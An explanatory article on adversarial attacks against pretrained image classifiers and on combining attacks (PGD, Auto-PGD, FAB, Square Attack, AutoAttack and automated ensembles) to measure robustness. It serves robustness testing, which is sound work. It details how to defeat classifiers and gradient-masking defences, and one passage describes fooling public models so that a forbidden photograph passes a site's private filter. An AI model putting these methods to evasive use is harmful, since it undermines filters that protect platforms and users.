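# Ensemble adversarial attacks on pretrained image models: what combined attacks reveal that single attacks miss

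## What does it mean to attack an image model, and to combine attacks?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a deliberate change to a picture, usually too slight for a person to notice, that makes the classifier give the wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the label that GoogLeNet, Google's image network, gave to a photograph by shifting its colour values by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), classifies such attacks as "evasion" because they alter the input to a trained model, whereas poisoning corrupts the training. NIST also notes that organisations become more exposed to attacks on machine learning as they come to rely on models that others trained.

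If a single attack causes few errors in such a model, either the model is strong or the attack was weak. Teams usually combine attacks to help tell which. But "combining attacks" can refer to four different procedures, which measure different things about a model.

### The classifier, its loss and its gradient

A pretrained image classifier is a neural network that has already been trained on a large collection of labelled pictures, which sets its weights (its adjustable numbers). An off-the-shelf model is a pretrained one that anyone can download, whether or not its makers trained it to resist attacks. The network receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a common test set with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. From these numbers the network computes one score per class, called a logit, and its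 answer is the class with the highest logit.

Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. The answer is "cat". The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the model has done on that picture:

$$L(x,y) = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class y, and the sum runs over all classes. The loss for the cat picture is 0.33. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 3.2, 3.6 and 0, the loss rises to 0.93 and the model's answer becomes "dog".

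The gradient of the loss with respect to the picture has one entry for each of the 3,072 numbers, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. After training has adjusted the weights to lower the loss, an attack keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the picture to raise the loss.

Goodfellow and colleagues used linear models to argue that tiny changes can fool a model because their effects add up across inputs. If a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though each input still changes by only ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so a model can handle grainy photographs well and still fail against an attacker.

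A standard model has learned only to keep the loss low on unaltered pictures. Adversarial training uses attacked pictures instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where θ stands for the weights, δ for the change to the picture and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation is an attack; the outer minimisation is training against it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, their standard network classified 99.2% of unaltered digits correctly and 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. The adversarially trained network kept 95.6% under the same attack.

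Models trained to resist attacks are less accurate on ordinary pictures. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues used reached 95.2% on unaltered pictures with standard training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with standard ones. Those trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than a standard model of the same architecture. A team that chooses a pretrained model by its accuracy score will therefore tend to get a standard one.

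Off-the-shelf models also differ in design. Convolutional networks, such as ResNet and ConvNeXt, slide small learned filters across the picture and build up from edges and textures to whole objects. Vision transformers (ViTs) cut the picture into square patches and can combine information from any two patches, however far apart. Image-text models such as CLIP learn from pictures paired with captions. To classify a picture, they compare it with short descriptions like "a photo of a dog" and pick the closest match, so the similarity scores serve as logits. All three have gradients, and the same attacks run on all of them.

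### What the attacker knows and may change

A robustness figure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows and which changes to the image are allowed. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goal, which may be to cause any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Most benchmark figures refer to the first goal, which is easier to achieve.

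In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs or has no access to the model at all. Mądry and colleagues measured how much this difference matters on their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, which classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when they attacked the model through its own gradients. When they ran the same attack on a separately trained copy and tested the original model on the resulting images, accuracy was 64.2%. With images made on a copy trained without adversarial examples, it was 86.0%.

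Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows everything about a defence, since its design is unlikely to stay secret. This assumption is realistic for an off-the-shelf model because the attacker can download the same file. If a company fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own pictures) and keeps the result private, the attacker has only partial knowledge of it, which NIST would call a gray-box setting.

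The size of a permitted change is usually measured with one of four norms. If four colour values in an image change by +3, 0, −4 and 0, in units of 1/255 (one step of an 8-bit image), the ℓ0 norm is 2, the number of values that changed. In the same units, the ℓ1 norm is 7, the sum of the sizes of the changes; the ℓ2 norm is 5, their straight-line length; and the ℓ∞ norm is 4, the largest single change. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the most that the chosen norm may reach. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, set the ℓ∞ budgets that most later work uses. The ℓ1 budgets and the ImageNet ℓ2 budget below are the reference values in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026).

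| Norm | Size of the example change | Usual budget, CIFAR-10 | Usual budget, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 2 values | none established | none established |
| ℓ1 | 7/255 | 12 | 40 |
| ℓ2 | 5/255 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 8/255 | 4/255 |

Neither the ℓ∞ budget nor the ℓ2 budget contains the other. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit. A model can resist faint noise spread over the whole picture and still do badly against large changes to a few values.

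Croce and colleagues say that the thresholds are small enough for the true label to stay the same, though attacks within them may not resemble what a real attacker would do. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10, because even simple detectors spot nearly all the attacked pictures. Carlini and colleagues accept that norm-bounded attacks match real threats poorly, but defend them by arguing that a model that fails against them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. They offer no measurements to support this judgement, but it seems a fair reason to treat the thresholds only as a common yardstick.

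### Robust accuracy, and why every measured figure is an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget. For n pictures,

$$\text{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \text{ with } \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\big]$$

where f(x) is the model's answer and the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Scionis and colleagues use an equivalent form: the share of pictures for which the smallest change that causes an error is larger than ε.

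The words "for every" make robust accuracy hard to measure, because nobody can try every change. Computing the exact figure is intractable in general, and Croce and colleagues point out that it is NP-hard (no known method solves all cases efficiently) even for networks with a single hidden layer. An attack tries only some changes. If one of them causes an error, that proves the model fails on that picture. If none does, the picture counts as safe, though an untried change might still break it. On a given set of pictures, the measured robust accuracy is therefore always at least as high as the true figure. A stronger attack lowers it towards the true figure by finding errors that a weaker attack missed.

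Certified methods, by contrast, prove that no change within the budget can succeed, which gives a lower bound on robustness. Croce and colleagues leave them out of the leaderboard because those bounds are often far too low, especially for models not trained for certification. In practice, a team has only upper bounds. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it would require showing that no attack works.

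Random testing is no substitute for an attack, which searches for inputs that make the system fail. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a tester who tries a million of them has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure.

### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It computes the gradient once and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

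$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM takes little compute, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that FGSM's inventors designed it for speed rather than for the best possible result. But the gradient describes the loss only near the original picture, and the slope may have changed direction after a full-sized step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a fresh gradient before each:

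$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

To illustrate a step, suppose two pixels have original values of 100 and 200 on the 0–255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2, the settings that Mądry and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. The permitted ranges are 92 to 108 and 192 to 208. If the gradients at the original picture are +0.3 and −0.02, FGSM moves the pixels straight to 108 and 192, because it uses only the signs. Now suppose PGD, which usually starts from a random point within the budget, has reached 107 and 195, where the gradients are +0.2 and +0.05. The second pixel's gradient has changed sign, so FGSM moved that pixel to the wrong end of its range. PGD raises both values by 2, to 109 and 197, and the projection pulls 109 back to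 108. The next step starts from 108 and 197.

A model's measured robustness depends on the attack used. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model was 56.1% accurate under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps, with the same weights and perturbation budget each time. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated the model's robustness by at least ten percentage points.

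Running PGD for longer is not enough to test every model reliably. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. If that held for every model, a tester would gain little by adding other gradient attacks. But Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found models on which PGD badly overestimates robustness. They responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that is now the standard test.

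### Four things "combining attacks" can mean

AutoAttack is an attack ensemble. It runs several attacks on the same picture under the same threat model and counts any success as a failure of the model. Suppose a model classifies 100 pictures correctly, and two attacks each fool it on 40 of them, with 30 in common. Either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool the model on 50 pictures, which lowers the figure to 50%. Since the model and the threat model haven't changed, the lower figure is simply a closer estimate of how robust the model is to one kind of change.

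In a union of threat models, the attacker does gain new powers. For each picture the attacker may choose, say, between faint noise and a small rotation, each with its own budget. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, separate two ways of scoring this. With S₁ to Sₙ as the sets of permitted changes and R as the error rate under attack,

$$R^{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R(S_i), \qquad R^{\max} = R(S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_n)$$

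If noise breaks 30 pictures in 100 and rotation breaks 30, the average error is 30%. The worst-case error, which counts a picture if either attack breaks it, is between 30%, if both break the same pictures, and 60%, if none overlap. Tramèr and Boneh regard the worst case as the right measure for security, since a real attacker would choose whatever works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the same worst case in training. A union test shows whether a model is robust to more than the one kind of change its developers had in mind. Adding another kind of change can lower the true robust accuracy as well as the estimate.

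A stacked attack applies several kinds of change to one picture, one after another. *CARBEN* (2022), a demonstration and leaderboard for such attacks, gives an everyday case: adjusting a camera's aperture alters the brightness, and a filter on the lens alters the colours. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write the result for n changes as

$$x' = A_{\pi(n)}\big(\cdots A_{\pi(2)}(A_{\pi(1)}(x))\big)$$

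where each A is one kind of change, such as hue, saturation, brightness, contrast or rotation, and π is the order. The order matters because each change acts on the result of the one before it. Take a pixel at 0.8. Adding 0.3 of brightness takes it to the ceiling of 1, and halving the contrast then gives 0.5. In the opposite order the pixel goes to 0.4 and then to 0.7. The attacker can therefore search over orders as well as strengths.

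Stacking tests whether a model that withstands each change alone also withstands them together. In the scheme of Hsiung and colleagues, each change keeps its full budget, so a stacked picture may fool the model simply because it has been changed more. Tramèr and Boneh avoided this by making two changes share one budget, so that using 60% of the permitted noise leaves room for 40% of the permitted rotation. They proved that for linear classifiers, mixing two kinds of norm-bounded noise in this way helps the attacker no more than choosing the better one. Mixing ℓ∞ noise with rotation and shifting did help more in the simple statistical model they studied, so a model that passes a union test may still fail against a stacked attack.

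In the remaining sense of combining attacks, the attacker has no access to the target model. Someone who wants a forbidden photograph to pass a website's private filter might download three public classifiers, alter the photograph until it fools all three, and upload it. The three classifiers form a surrogate ensemble. The attacker hopes the picture will fool the filter too, because different networks often misclassify the same attacked picture, an older observation that Goodfellow and colleagues repeat. This tests whether an outsider could fool the model without seeing its weights. If the outsider fails, that is little evidence that the model would resist an attacker who has the weights, because robustness to white-box attacks implies robustness to black-box attacks but not the reverse, as Carlini and colleagues note.

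## How can a set of attacks find failures that each one misses?

An attack ensemble breaks every picture that at least one of its members breaks. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, write this as a maximum. Let Q(A, x) be 1 if attack A fools the model on picture x and 0 if it does not. For an ensemble E made of attacks A₁ to Aₘ,

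$$Q(E,x)=\max_{i=1,\dots,m} Q(A_i,x)$$

If the model classified all the pictures correctly before the attack, its robust accuracy against an ensemble is the fraction of pictures it still classifies correctly under every attack in the ensemble. This is at most its robust accuracy against the strongest single attack, because every picture counted for the ensemble is also counted for that attack.

Take ten correctly classified pictures and three attacks:

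| Attacks used | Pictures broken | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 | 40% |
| C | 1, 2, 8 | 70% |
| A and B | 1 to 7 | 30% |
| A and C | 1 to 6, and 8 | 30% |
| A, B and C | 1 to 8 | 20% |

C looks much weaker than B, but adding C to A lowers the figure exactly as much as adding B does. A tester who ranked the attacks by their separate scores and kept the best two would miss picture 8. An attack improves an ensemble when it succeeds on pictures where the other attacks fail, even if there are few of them.

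The average of the three separate figures is 50%, which is the accuracy to expect against an attacker who tries one randomly chosen attack on each picture. Robust accuracy, as defined earlier, depends on whether any permitted change fools the model, so the average doesn't measure it. Adding an attack that never fools the model would even raise the average to 62.5%, while the union figure would stay at 20%.

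Liu and colleagues also prove that an attack adds no more to a large ensemble than to a smaller one contained in it. For example, C breaks three pictures alone, but only one that A and B both miss. A tester can't tell from the proof when to stop adding attacks, because one that works on a different principle might still break pictures 9 and 10. Knowing why an attack fails therefore helps a tester add one that doesn't fail for the same reason.

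### When the step size is wrong

PGD moves every pixel by a fixed step. The attack can jump back and forth over the best point if the step is too large, or may never reach it if the step is too small. Croce and Hein found that the loss under a fixed step usually levels off after a few iterations, so running the attack for longer gains little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step as it runs, so the tester chooses only the number of iterations.

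1. The step starts at 2ε, wide enough to carry a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

2. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z and then blends in the previous move, which gives the search momentum:

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+0.75\,(z^{k+1}-x^{k})+0.25\,(x^{k}-x^{k-1})\big)$$

If the last move raised a pixel by 4 and the ordinary step would now lower it by 4, the pixel goes down by only 2, which reduces the oscillation.

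3. At set checkpoints the attack reviews its progress. With 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch leaves time to explore with large steps.

4. The step halves if either of two conditions holds. One is that fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. The other is that the step did not shrink at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. This second test catches cycles: a search that climbs for three steps and falls back on the fourth can pass the 75% test while getting nowhere.

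5. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point so far, and the smaller steps explore its surroundings.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, with and without momentum) on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. Using cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with robust accuracy at 54.0% under Auto-PGD and 54.8% under the PGD version that most often did best. Auto-PGD lost mostly on models with misleading gradients, where the extreme fixed step of 2ε worked best because it turned PGD into a crude random search.

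Changing the loss made a larger difference. With the DLR loss described below, Auto-PGD's average fell to 48.5%.

### When the gradient vanishes

A model shows gradient masking when its gradients are useless to an attacker although attack pictures still exist. One way to produce it is to make the model extremely confident. Writing p_i for the probability that the model gives class i, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

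$$\nabla_x L=(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose the logits are 20, 10 and 5, and the correct class has the 20. The model gives that class a probability of 0.99995, so every term in the gradient has a weight of about 0.00005 or less. The ℓ∞ version of PGD still works with a gradient this small because it uses only the sign. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change the model's answer to any picture, but it lowers the runner-up's probability to about 10⁻⁴³⁴. That is far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so the computer rounds it to zero and rounds the correct class's probability to one. The gradient is then exactly zero and has no sign, so PGD stops changing the picture.

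Croce and Hein designed the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss to avoid this:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y)=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{s_1-s_3}$$

Here s₁ is the highest logit and s₃ is the third highest. Multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by 100, so the fraction stays the same.

| Logits | Cross-entropy's weight on the correct class | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|
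| 20, 10, 5 | −0.000046 | −10/15 = −0.67 |
| 2000, 1000, 500 | 0 after rounding | −1000/1500 = −0.67 |

The DLR loss is between −1 and 0 when the model classifies an image correctly and positive when it doesn't. For the cat picture, the loss is −0.25 with the original logits of 4, 3 and 0, and it rises to 0.11 after the change that moved them to 3.2, 3.6 and 0.

Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, measured how much a model's confidence and an attack's step size can make the model look more robust than it is. They tested a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 that its developers had trained with a new loss but without adversarial training. PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it 90.2% accurate. When they divided the logits by a million, the same attack reduced accuracy to 12.9%, and a larger step size reduced it further to 2.5%.

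Carlini and Wagner's older loss uses only the numerator of DLR. It contains no exponentials, so its gradient vanishes far less easily, but it still changes with the scale of the logits. On individual models, its results were up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR's and at most 5 points better, so neither loss is best for every model. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found no single loss reliable enough, and obtained stronger attacks by switching between losses within one run. Combining cross-entropy with DLR in this way lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.39 points on average.

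### Other ways a model can hide its gradient

Overconfidence is only one source of masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three kinds that follow from a defence's design:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. A defence that first rounds every pixel to one of 16 levels has this effect: a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.
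- Stochastic gradients come from models that add randomness, so the gradient differs each time the attacker computes it.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients arise when a defence runs a network over and over, feeding each output back in. The gradient has to pass through every round and may grow or shrink beyond use.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. It found that seven relied on obscuring the gradients that attacks use, and it broke six of those seven completely. To get past a rounding step, for example, an attacker can run it normally when computing the model's answer but ignore it when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still good enough to follow.

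Masking can also be unintentional, since training may produce a network whose gradients point in unhelpful directions. Athalye and his co-authors list five symptoms: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks missed, a larger budget brings no more successes, and an attack with no limit still fails on some pictures, although it could replace the picture with a different one. Each symptom is evidence that the gradient search has gone wrong, but their absence proves little. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found that the five do not cover every case, even though researchers had been treating them as a sufficient test.

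### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

An attack that counts any wrong class as a success tends to push towards whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and it can fail even when another wrong class is reachable. Suppose a cat picture scores 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck, and that no permitted change lifts dog above cat, but one would lift truck above both. An attack on the highest-scoring wrong class uses its iterations raising the dog score, whereas an attack aimed at truck may succeed.

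*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) introduces an attack called MultiTargeted. Each restart targets a different wrong class t and increases z_t − z_y, the logit of t minus the logit of the correct class y. In two simple constructed examples, ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds 75% and 25% of the time. MultiTargeted always succeeds in the 75% example.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss:

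$$\text{DLR}_t(x,y)=\frac{z_t-z_y}{s_1-\tfrac{1}{2}(s_3+s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change because the original one fails when t is the third-ranked class. The numerator and denominator are then equal in size and opposite in sign, so the loss is stuck at −1 and the attack has no gradient to follow. The new version uses the fourth-highest logit, s₄, so it works only on models with at least four classes.

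Trying every wrong class would be slow on ImageNet, which has 999 for each picture. Croce and Hein target only the nine that score highest on the unaltered picture. They compared this targeted attack with five random restarts of the untargeted version on models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases, by up to 12.5 points. On MNIST the untargeted version was usually better, so targeting, too, suits some models more than others.

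### FAB: looking for the smallest change

PGD looks for any error within a fixed perturbation budget. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) is a minimum-norm attack, which means it looks for the smallest change that causes an error. It follows the decision boundary, the surface where the model's answer switches from one class to another.

FAB starts by treating the model as if it were linear near the current picture. For a rival class t, the estimated distance to the boundary is then

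$$d=\frac{|z_t-z_y|}{\|\nabla z_t-\nabla z_y\|_q}$$

where the norm in the denominator depends on the one that measures the change; for ℓ2 changes it is ℓ2 as well. Suppose the correct class leads by 2, and the lead shrinks by 3 for each unit added to one pixel and by 4 for each unit added to another. The ℓ2 distance is 2/5 = 0.4, and raising the two pixels by 0.24 and 0.32 would reach the estimated boundary. Multiplying the logits by 100 gives 200/500, which is also 0.4. FAB is therefore immune to the scaling problem that stops PGD. On the overconfident ResNet-110 it left 0.3% accuracy with no adjustment.

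Real networks aren't linear, so FAB recomputes the estimate after every move. Repeating the move alone would reach the boundary but could end far from the original picture. So at each step, FAB also finds the point on the estimated boundary nearest to the original and gives it a weight of up to 10% in choosing the next position (5% in the tests on ImageNet pictures). It overshoots slightly to make sure it crosses the boundary. Once the model's answer changes, FAB records the picture, moves a tenth of the way back towards the original and restarts from there, so later crossings tend to be closer. A short final search along the line to the original reduces any excess distance that remains.

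One run of an attack that searches for the smallest successful change gives robust accuracy at every budget. If the smallest changes it finds for three pictures are 3/255, 7/255 and 12/255, the model fails on two of the pictures at a budget of 8/255 and on one at 4/255. PGD would need a new run for each budget.

Croce and Hein compared FAB with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in 30 combinations of model and ℓ∞ budget, with 100 restarts for each attack. FAB gave the lowest robust accuracy of all the attacks tested in 17 combinations, and PGD in 12. In the worst case, the robust accuracy measured with FAB was 17.1 percentage points higher than with the best attack, and with PGD it was 10.7 points higher. A tester who ran only one of the two could therefore have substantially overestimated some model's robustness.

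FAB computes a gradient for every class at every step, which takes a lot of computation on data with many classes. AutoAttack uses a version that targets one incorrect class at a time, so the computation per step does not grow with the number of classes.

### Square Attack: searching without gradients

FAB still needs gradients that point in roughly the right direction. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduces a black-box attack that uses only the model's scores, without gradients. The attack makes a random change to the image and keeps it only if it shrinks the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class.

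For ℓ∞ budgets, the search starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which shifts each colour channel by either +ε or −ε. The attack then picks a square at a random position, adds +2ε or −2ε to each of its colour channels, and clips any value that leaves the permitted range. With ε = 8, subtracting 16 moves a value from 8 above its original to 8 below, while clipping keeps a value that is already 8 below where it is. Every value therefore stays the full ε away from its original throughout the attack, except in pixels close to pure black or white.

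The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early ones make coarse changes and later ones refine them. With AutoAttack's settings on a 32 × 32 image, they start 29 pixels wide, drop to 20 pixels after 10 tries, and reach 4 pixels after 4,000 tries.

The square shape matters because a convolutional network's filters are also small squares. Among shapes of equal area, a square fully covers the most filter positions, so it can affect many of them at once. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, changing pixel values by at most 0.05 on a 0-to-1 scale. Fooling the model took an average of 73 queries with squares that had a single sign per colour channel, compared with 401 when they changed scattered pixels with independent signs.

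Square Attack is useful in an ensemble when a model masks its gradients. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against ℓ∞ attacks does this under ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the network kept 79.6% accuracy against PGD with one start and 59.8% with 100 restarts, but only 16.7% against one run of Square Attack. Adding restarts improved PGD, but far too slowly to reveal how weak the model was.

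### How AutoAttack chains its four attacks

The standard version of AutoAttack runs its members in a fixed order:

1. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss, aimed at any wrong class, with one start.
2. Auto-PGD on the targeted DLR loss, once for each of nine wrong classes.
3. Targeted FAB, also for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries.

Each run of the three gradient attacks has 100 iterations. All settings are the same for every model, so testers don't have to tune them, and results from different teams can be compared. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how models leak their training data, still uses the same four attacks to measure robustness.

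Each attack runs only on the pictures that survived the earlier attacks. In the example with ten pictures, attack A runs on all ten and breaks the first six. Attack B runs on pictures 7 to 10 and breaks picture 7. Attack C runs on pictures 8 to 10 and breaks picture 8, leaving two unbroken. Skipping broken pictures saves computing time without changing the result, because a picture counts as broken once any attack succeeds on it.

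If the model and attacks give the same results every time, the order doesn't affect the final figure either. It does affect how many new failures each attack adds. C would add three if it ran first but adds one when it runs last, so a log of new failures per attack is a poor measure of each attack's strength.

The later attacks in an ensemble take much more computation than the earlier ones and usually find few extra failures. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one robust CIFAR-10 model, the running total of passes through the network per picture was 196 after the first attack, 1,440 after the second, 3,290 after FAB and 6,683 after Square Attack. On three robust models, FAB and Square Attack together raised the share of fooled pictures by at most 0.2 percentage points. On a fourth model, which masked its gradients, Square Attack alone raised it from 75.6%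 to 86.5%. Melis, Scionis and colleagues question whether the full set is worth the computation on models without masking. That is a fair point about a model someone has already examined, but a tester who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't yet know whether it masks its gradients, and Square Attack is one way to find out.

### Averaging over a model's randomness

Some models add random noise to a picture or randomly transform it before classifying it. A gradient computed from one random draw may point the wrong way for the next. A picture that fools the model once may also not fool it again.

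The remedy, Expectation over Transformation, came from work on physical objects. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) wanted a pattern that would fool a classifier from many angles and under different lighting. They raised the target class's average score over a range of transformations, rather than its score for one view. At each step they sampled some transformations, computed the gradient through each and followed the average. They used this method to colour a 3D-printed turtle, and the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs and a turtle in 2.

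The same calculation works when the model itself applies the random transformations, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

Averaging gradients reduces the noise that a model's randomness adds to them. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is +0.1 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A single gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, compared with 67% for the average of 20. That advantage adds up over thousands of pixels and many steps, but each step takes 20 times as much computation.

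For randomised models, Croce and Hein average 20 gradients in Auto-PGD and use its untargeted losses. They change Square Attack so that it keeps a square only if the loss improves on average over 20 runs of the model. They leave out FAB because it stops at the decision boundary, where a slight random shift can restore the correct answer. Cross-entropy was the most effective loss on these models. It keeps lowering the model's confidence in the correct class even after the answer has changed, so the next random draw is less likely to restore the correct answer.

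### Letting a program choose the ensemble

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's members by hand. Liu and colleagues automated the choice with a method called AutoAE. Starting with no attacks, it repeatedly adds the combination of attack and iteration count that breaks the most new pictures per iteration. Suppose that in the earlier example A and B each need 100 iterations and C needs 20. C breaks 3 pictures in 20 iterations, a better rate than A's 6 in 100, so AutoAE would add C first, even though it looked weakest. A and B would then tie, with four new pictures each.

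Because returns diminish, this greedy method is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best success rate that any ensemble from the same pool could reach with the same number of iterations. The guarantee covers only the model and pictures used to build the ensemble. For other models the evidence is experimental. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2 on two middling CIFAR-10 models and ran them on 45 leading defences. The new ensembles matched or beat the existing ones on all but one defence, though often by very little. For example, on the top-ranked ℓ∞ model for CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE. Scionis and colleagues have since applied greedy selection to minimum-norm attacks, building their ensembles on 17 models and testing them on 13 others.

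Another approach adapts a single attack to the model during the test. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) introduces Adaptive Auto Attack, which begins each run by pushing the logits in a particular direction before the main search. The first directions are random, and later restarts favour directions similar to those that succeeded on the model being tested. The attack also drops the images with the lowest loss, which it can rarely get the model to misclassify, and uses the saved iterations on the rest. Dropped images count as robust, so the result is still a valid upper bound on robustness. On nearly 50 models, the method gave lower robust accuracy than existing methods with about a tenth of the iterations.

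A program can also search for sequences of attacks, in which each attack starts from the picture that the previous one produced. *Composite Adversarial Attacks* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used a genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines candidate solutions, to build such sequences from 32 attacks. All the steps share one budget, so this still tests a single kind of change. But the failures a sequence finds are not simply the union of those its attacks would find separately. The order matters, because a poor early attack can leave a later one with a worse starting point.

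*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) widens the search to include loss functions and changes to the network. On ten models, it found between 3% and 50% more adversarial images than AutoAttack. Mao and colleagues' sequences had improved on AutoAttack by at most 1% on adversarially trained models. The wider search imitates what a human expert does in an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues argue that no program can fully replace this work.

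## How much lower is measured robustness when attacks are combined?

In 2020 Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network whose makers had published a robust accuracy of 66.9%. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss left it 69.6% accurate, which seemed to support the claim. FAB left it 29.1% accurate, and the four attacks of AutoAttack together left it 26.9% accurate. Combining attacks therefore lowered the figure by 43 points or by 2, depending on which single attack serves as the comparison. In general,

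$$\text{RA}_{\text{one}}-\text{RA}_{\text{ens}}=(\text{RA}_{\text{one}}-\text{RA}_{\text{best}})+(\text{RA}_{\text{best}}-\text{RA}_{\text{ens}})$$

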